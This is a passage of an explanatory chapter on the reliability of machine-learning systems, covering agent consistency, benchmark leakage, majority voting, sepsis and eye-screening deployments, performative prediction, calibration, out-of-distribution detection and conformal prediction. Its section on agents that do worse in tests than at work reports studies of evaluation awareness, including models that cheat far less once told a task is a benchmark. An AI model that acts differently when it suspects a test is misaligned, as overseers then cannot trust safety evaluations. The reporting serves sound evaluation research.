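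The main finding is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate 80.0%. Their overall reliability scores, which average the first three dimensions, are 0.69 and 0.85. Part of the contrast arises because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. But the most accurate agent also closes about three-quarters of the least accurate agent's gap to perfect accuracy, and only half of its gap to perfect reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

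In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Later models have improved quickly on short questions. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used to select the prompts, got all sixteen answers right in 54.2% of families, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4%. It is unclear whether agents have improved as much on longer tasks.

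Even a highly capable model's reliability needs to be measured separately unless its accuracy is 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy is also reliable, because it is consistent by definition. Below that level, models with equal accuracy can behave very differently, as the two agents with 60% accuracy illustrate.

### When the answers leak

The Princeton researchers also found three ways an agent could get GAIA's answers during the test. The agent could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the questions and answers. The researchers blocked all three before publishing their final results.

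Answers can also leak earlier, when the training text a developer collects from the web includes copies of a test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number.

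*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports strong evidence that benchmark questions have leaked into publicly released models. Its method gives a model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it continue writing after its answer. Another test question counts as leaked only if the model writes it out in full with its correct answer, and it did not appear in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

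The paper then recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first to last among the four models tested, while DeepSeek's falls only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The adjusted figures are pessimistic about the leaked questions, because a model might have solved some of them without having seen them. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval, for example, is 3.7%, which clearly does not measure its programming ability. The test may also miss some questions that a model has seen, because the model does not write them out.

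Changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the new versions may simply be harder, but there are also more direct signs that the model had earlier exposure to the tests. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task did not mention them.

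Repeating a test doesn't reveal whether its answers leaked into the training data. A model that has memorised an answer will probably give it every time, so its pass^k on that question will be high too. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private for this reason.

### Can repetition buy reliability?

A user who knows that a model is inconsistent can run it several times and combine the results. This works very well if a program can recognise a correct answer, as it can for many proofs. If each independent try has a 90% chance of success, at least one of three tries succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the user keeps an answer that passes the check.

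Extra tries can't help with a prompt that the model always fails. With a perfect checker and four tries per prompt on Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy would rise from 68.7% to 83.6%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's would rise only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

Without a way to check answers, the user can sample several and take the majority answer. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if the model is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three is right only 22% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models checked steps in mathematical solutions. On one measure with altered solutions, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0% because the model consistently applied the wrong rule.

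Voters that share mistakes also add less information than their number suggests. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ voters, each right with probability $p$, when the average correlation between them is $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

If the voters are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. At $\rho = 0.3$, fifteen voters have the same variance as about three independent ones, and even a thousand have more variance than four independent ones.

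Different models' errors are not necessarily independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting among three answers from the same model made little difference in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, where it changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

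Shared errors matter when several agents check each other's work. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 0.1% get past all of them, but if they all miss the same faults, 10% do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the 0.1% figure doesn't apply to them. An organisation can still choose how many votes to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to set this threshold when wrongly accepting something is more, or less, harmful than wrongly rejecting it.

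A user can test whether repetition is worth paying for by running the model several times on a few tasks with known answers. If the model gets a task right in most runs but not all, voting should help. If it makes the same mistake every time, the user needs a different model, a tool or a person for that task.

Retrying also assumes that a failed try does no harm. A developer can throw away a program that fails its tests, but an airline may not be able to recover a refund that an agent sent to the wrong customer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations that Rabanser and colleagues found in τ-bench. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is not acceptable when it works alone.

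## What happens when models leave the test set?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many American hospitals run software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly install these tools without first testing them on their own patients.

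In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on patients in Michigan. According to a review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model's AUC was 0.63, lower than earlier reports and not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. It caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so in at least one of them the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

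*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already. An alert that follows the order can therefore be correct without giving the doctor new information, just as a chest tube on an X-ray reveals a collapsed lung that someone has already treated. Some comparisons also used non-clinical labels, which are only a proxy for the disease. A billing code, for example, records what a hospital charged for. The model also did not transfer well between hospitals.

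Other sepsis systems have done worse in use than in development, though not always so badly. *Transforming sepsis management* lists an AUC of 0.97 for the TREWS system in internal testing and 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own patient records. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, starting when each system switched to it. The old version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new one had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84.

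The new model therefore ranked patients about as well as Epic had promised, and at two of the four systems it did better. The details still differed a great deal between places:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded as too early to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
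| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Part of the variation comes from differences between the hospitals' patients. At Michigan and Oregon, which are large specialist centres, fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with most cases at Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. The right alert threshold also differs between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

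A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. MetroHealth has the highest AUC in the table, but only about 180 of every 10,000 visits there involve sepsis. A threshold that catches 108 of those cases also flags about 4% of the other 9,820 visits, or roughly 390, so about one in five flagged visits involves sepsis.

The last column depends on how quickly each hospital takes and processes blood, because during the first hour of a visit the model cannot give a reliable score without a blood count. In Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could score them, and the study left these cases out. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases. A faster laboratory could raise that share without any change to the model.

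The AUCs in the table are also based on one prediction per hospital stay, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and staff have to respond to individual alerts. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

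The study gives strong grounds for replacing the old model, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025. It was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only around 1,500 ophthalmologists, so a program that reads photographs of the retina could help many people. In development, such programs had a sensitivity and specificity above 90% for detecting disease that needs a specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested one on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

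A model that grades photographs in a clinic depends on staff being able to take usable ones. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's eye-screening system. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A test on gradable photographs could not have measured these effects. Suppose a model correctly grades 95% of gradable photographs, but one photograph in five is too dark or blurred to grade. Its test score is 95%, but it gives a correct answer for only 76% of patients.

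*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports better results from a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The system analysed their photographs on the spot between December 2018 and March 2020, and its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. Patients whose photographs it could not grade were among the 31.5% referred for further care. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study shows that the system can work well under supervision. It doesn't show how patients would fare without the specialists, whose time is scarce in the country.

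### Years after the test

A model that works well when a hospital or bank installs it may get worse as conditions change. In a study of loans, Rahman and Tabassum replayed the years 2010 to 2018 to compare ways of keeping a credit model up to date. Each year a lender could do nothing, recalibrate the model (adjust its stated probabilities without changing how it ranks borrowers), retrain it, or do both, at assigned costs of 0, 1, 5 and 6 respectively.

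Rahman and Tabassum assume that retraining a model costs five times as much as recalibrating it, so retraining every year for nine years costs as much as 45 recalibrations. A policy that acted only when the data had changed enough cut that cost by about 73%, though the saving depends on the assumed cost ratio. Its results were also steadier from year to year, and it ranked borrowers only slightly less well. Rahman and Tabassum found the policy by trying many thresholds on the same nine years, so a lender who has to set the thresholds in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

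### Predictions that change the outcome

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper's framework also covers people who change their own data to get a better result, like the mango seller who stains green fruit.

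Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution that arises once people act on the predictions of a model with weights $\theta$. The model's average loss in use, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\mathrm{loss}(z;\theta)\big]$$

The weights appear twice because changing them alters both the predictions and the data that determine whether the predictions are right.

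A coin-tossing example from the paper can be restated as a small lending problem. A bank lends to two equally large groups. When everyone pays the same interest, 70% of group A and 30% of group B default. The model predicts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for A and $0.5-\theta$ for B, and the bank sets interest rates accordingly. The actual rates then become

$$\text{A: } 0.7 + 0.25\,\theta \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.3 - 0.25\,\theta$$

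The bank's old records give $\theta = 0.2$, which predicts the past default rates exactly. Once the bank uses the model, 75% of group A default instead of 70%. The bank retrains on the new data, raises its prediction to 75%, and sees the default rate rise again:

| Model | Predicted default rate in A | Actual default rate in A |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained once | 75.0% | 76.3% |
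| Retrained twice | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| After many rounds | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Lowest performative risk | 90.0% | 80.0% |

After many rounds, retraining no longer changes the model, a state Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The bank's predictions now match the outcomes, so checking their accuracy would reveal no problem. But the model has raised group A's default rate by almost seven percentage points and lowered group B's by the same amount.

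The model in the last row overstates group A's risk by ten points, yet it has the lowest average squared error in use, 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Its error is lower because extreme predictions push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. A bank that cared only about prediction error would therefore have a reason to make group A's loans fail more often.

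Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the stable model is close to the model with the lowest performative risk. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model reach the model with the highest performative risk.

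Stability is therefore a weak guarantee, although it is often easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that update as data arrive will converge to stability. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes retraining methods that limit the change from one model to the next or protect under-represented groups. It also warns that such methods may favour models that make the data less varied, which can increase bias.

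Doctors and nurses respond to predictions too. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture of a body fluid. An alert that prompts those orders can help produce the sepsis label it is scored against, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. An alert could also lower measured accuracy if it leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, because the warning then looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues think such effects were limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly and staff at all four systems had already been receiving alerts from the old model.

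### Agents that do worse in tests than at work

A language model can also respond to signs that it is in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' success rates in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their success rates on similar decisions in ordinary use. The evaluations give an agent a long task in which it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

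All six models did worse in the evaluations than in production. This was unexpected, since the usual worry is that a model will behave better when its reasoning identifies a test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was measuring.

To look for a cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's objective substantially raised the success rate when the stated objective was correct and lowered it when it was incorrect. The experiment shows that an agent's interpretation of a test can change its score. It doesn't establish how much of the original gap comes from wrong interpretations, because the evidence for that is a correlation across only six models.

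Models differ in how far their test scores fall below their real-world performance, so a developer can't rely on a low test score as a safety margin. Suppose agent A makes the right decision 95% of the time in real use and 75% of the time in the test, while agent B scores 90% and 85%. A developer comparing test scores would release B, which is the less safe of the two. If a later version of A scored 90% in the test, it might have become better at handling warnings, or only better at working out what the test was for. A model that regularly identifies the test's purpose could score higher in the test than in real use, and the evaluation would then make it look safer than it is.

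There is some evidence of a gap in that more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The result does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because a line that mentions "agent behaviour" also hints at the objective.

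One response is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model in realistic conversation contexts before its release. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, examined kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency in production had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous production rate did. Models also classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

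Outside researchers often have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public ones could help.

### Releasing a model in stages

When tests can't reproduce the conditions of real use, a developer can begin with limited real use and watch it closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from the incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in production.

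A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 applies the same idea to medicine. An app from the company Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and can prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild or moderate acne. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes how the supervision loosens:

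| Prescriptions | Role of doctors |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Take part before the prescription is issued |
| Up to 500 | Review each prescription afterwards |
| After 500 | Review a sample afterwards |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months. It relaxes certain rules for Nolla Health but does not endorse the company's app. Nolla Health may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm that the app's output causes.

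The size of each stage limits what the doctors can learn from it. If the app makes a serious mistake with probability $p$ for each patient, independently, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 3.0% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but a drug with more dangerous side effects would need much longer stages.

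The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every mistake and that later patients resemble the first 500. People who sign up in the first weeks may be younger or have clearer photographs than those who sign up later. The continuing checks on a sample could reveal such a change if doctors review enough cases from each kind of patient.

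## Can a model signal when it should not be trusted?

Doctors who review only a sample of an app's prescriptions would like to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which could help identify them. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of answers with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

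A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. The AUC in the last column measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, counting ties as half:

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
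| B | 99% | 95% | 97.4% | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who checks every answer below 97% will find all four mistakes. A developer with enough labelled examples could correct model B's calibration by replacing 99% with 100% and 95% with 0%. Replacing model A's confidence values in this way can't improve its discrimination, because every answer has the same confidence. In Princeton's tests of agents, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently and has sometimes worsened, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*.

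### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. Suppose a model is right on 98% of the 500 questions where it is most confident, 90% of the next 300 and 60% of the last 200. If it answers everything, its error rate is 12%. If it skips the last 200, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate to 5%. If it answers only the first 500, coverage falls to 50% and the error rate to 2%. Model A can't lower its error rate this way, because any threshold either keeps all its answers or removes them all.

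Withholding doubtful outputs can greatly reduce coverage. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's summaries of medical documents. In one test, a second model scored how well the source supported each sentence, and a rule withheld any summary whose average score fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that at most 15% of all summaries would both pass and contain an unsupported sentence. Across five datasets, the rule withheld between 28% and 79% of the summaries, including 10% to 44% of those in which every sentence was supported.

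The 15% target is also weaker than it may seem, because it counts errors as a share of all summaries, including the withheld ones. In one set of hospital discharge summaries, 21.5% passed, and 14.7% of the whole set passed despite containing an unsupported sentence, so about two-thirds of the summaries that reached a reader contained an error. Bedi and colleagues preferred to keep every draft and flag individual sentences for a clinician to check, which met the same target by flagging 8% to 24% of the sentences.

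### Confidence far from the training data

Selective prediction fails if the model assigns high confidence to inputs it has no basis for classifying. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, have this problem. ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero. Networks that use it divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input.

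Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards in a straight line. It eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each category's score changes at a constant rate. If one category's score rises faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit. With two categories and a lead of $g$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If the lead grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two categories have the same linear weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.

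Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing them by 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high on distant inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. But a network can still be over 90% confident about meaningless images within those limits, as Salvatore and colleagues' noise-like pictures show. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by making half of each training batch noise and training the network to give every category equal probability on it. They also searched for small changes to the noise that raised confidence, and trained on the altered noise. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated image collections, while accuracy on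 the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes another remedy, an extra category whose probability provably exceeds that of the real categories far from the training data.

### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

A developer can also build a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, an approach usually called out-of-distribution detection. The detector trains only on familiar examples but must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether the detector's error is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible for its family of rules as the training set grows. They proved that, in general, no single algorithm can guarantee this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

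One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose an unfamiliar fruit can have the same colour and softness as a ripe mango. If that fruit is rare, the detector should accept everything that looks like a ripe mango, but if it is common, the detector should reject all such fruit. The training data contain only mangoes, so they give no information about how common the other fruit will be.

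Detection can be impossible even without overlap. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves this when three conditions hold:

- The family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for typical neural networks of a fixed size.
- For every possible input, at least one rule in the family would reject it.
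- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in the family can accept.

A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and without further assumptions an input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues identify cases where a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, for instance when the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of rules is flexible enough. They conclude that no single detection algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

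Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the detector may use any rule and the number of examples it needs may depend on the data. But detection becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are always at least some known distance apart. If every unfamiliar fruit is more than 0.1 away from every possible mango in the square of colour and softness, then any fruit within 0.1 of a mango in the shopper's records must be a mango. A detector that accepts only such fruit never accepts an unfamiliar one, and it wrongly rejects fewer mangoes as the records grow.

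The square can be divided into 225 cells, each less than 0.1 across, so a moderate number of mangoes is enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, even dividing each of the 3,072 pixel values into two ranges gives $2^{3072}$ cells. Real photographs occupy very few of them, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like this one.

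Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does not catch every error. A photograph of a duck on grass may contain nothing unfamiliar, but a classifier that relies on the background will still misclassify it.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the model's confidence to be calibrated. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. With 999 examples and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

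1. Collect 999 labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each example a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from $(999+1) \times 0.9 = 900$.
4. For a new input, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

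If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a photograph probabilities of 55% for duck, 30% for goose and 10% for swan, the set contains "duck" and "goose".

To prove the guarantee, add the new example's score for its correct label to the other 999, and assume there are no ties. If the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is among the 900 smallest, so

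$$\Pr(\text{correct label in the set}) = \frac{900}{1000} = 90\%$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but a poor model produces sets too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, a typical set would contain about 900 of 1,000 categories.

A distribution shift breaks the step about ranks. If images from a new hospital are harder, their scores will tend to rank near the top. The correct label's score might then exceed the threshold 25% of the time, so the sets would contain that label only 75% of the time. The procedure would still run normally, and the hospital would need new labels to measure the drop in coverage.

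Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with one fixed calibration set of 1,000 examples, the true figure is typically between 88% and 92%. The 90% is also an average over people, so the guarantee holds even if the prediction sets always contain the right answer for 90% of patients and never for the other 10%. A developer can calibrate separately for each known group, but no method can guarantee 90% for every possible input without further assumptions.

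### Medical summaries from a different source

Bedi and colleagues used conformal methods to set the thresholds for flagging unsupported sentences in medical summaries. They used a related method to highlight sentences in the source document that seemed important but were missing from the summary. They aimed to leave no more than 15% of a document's true omissions unhighlighted on average, with 95% confidence. When the calibration and test documents came from the same dataset, the average share left unhighlighted was between 2.0% and 10.4%.

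They then applied the omission thresholds from each of the five datasets to the other four. The share of missed omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other. The guarantee did not cover these transfers, because the calibration documents were not exchangeable with the new ones. Bedi and colleagues attribute the good results largely to the margin that the thresholds had left below the target. That margin is partly due to how many sentences the method highlights. When the thresholds were used on the dataset they came from, it highlighted 62% to 72% of all source sentences in the three datasets with the longest documents.

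The flags for unsupported sentences had less margin. When the researchers calibrated them on the shorter discharge records and tested them on the longer ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged error, compared with 12.7% when they split the records at random. Longer documents give more opportunities for error. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing an unflagged error, a 10-sentence summary has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence summary has an 18% chance.

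The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as an omission, which in this study was OpenAI's GPT-5. When two clinicians labelled 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the share of omissions missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The highlighting did seem useful in practice. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the system pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

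### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may not need to know which answers are wrong if it can tell that overall accuracy has fallen. Several methods try to estimate accuracy at a new site from unlabelled inputs. One uses a confidence threshold. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar data, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, then uses the share of new examples above that level as the accuracy estimate. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new data. A third compares the mix of labels the model predicts for the new data with the true mix in the familiar data.

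Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured whether each method ranked the models in the right order of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows the three methods described above on eight datasets:

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Mix of labels |
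|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

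In the last three rows, the new data come from a group for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, models trained on celebrity photographs tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Estimated accuracy can therefore be high when true accuracy is low.

To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single categories of PACS, a dataset without strong shortcuts. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so testing on a narrow group does not by itself cause the failure. However, they did not include the method based on the mix of labels in this test. Everyone in the blond group has the same correct label, so a model that gets them all right predicts a mix very unlike that of the training data. This could explain the strongly negative figures in the last column without any shortcut.

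Even a correlation of 1 shows only that the estimates rank the models correctly, since every estimate could be 20 points too high. Because these methods use no new labels, they cannot detect concept shift.

### Retraining when the data drift

An organisation that detects a change still has to decide what to do about it. In the loan study by Rahman and Tabassum, the policy that acted only after enough change compared each year's distribution of every input, such as income or home ownership, with recent years and averaged the differences into one drift score. It then chose an action:

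| Drift score | Action |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Moderate | Recalibrate if calibration is poor, otherwise none |
| High | Retrain, and also recalibrate if calibration or ranking is poor |

Over nine years, this policy retrained the model once, at an assigned cost of 5, and recalibrated it twice, at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 7. Rahman and Tabassum report 12, which would fit if they also counted the initial training. They report 45 for retraining every year. The average AUC was 0.608 without updates, 0.641 with this policy and 0.661 with yearly retraining, so the policy achieved about three-fifths of the improvement in ranking that yearly retraining gave.

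Recalibrating every year reduced the average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but results varied more from year to year than with no updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration adjusted the model too much in response to noise in a single year's data. The drift policy's advantage in steadiness is uncertain because, with only nine years of data, its margin of error overlapped with those of the other policies.

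The policy takes no action when the drift score is low, even if the model's calibration and ranking have become poor. If the same kinds of people applied for loans but a recession made many more of them default, the inputs would show little drift and the model would stay in place. A lender could avoid this by also triggering an update whenever accuracy falls, but it may take years to learn which borrowers default.

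## Can an operator make a model produce what is asked for?

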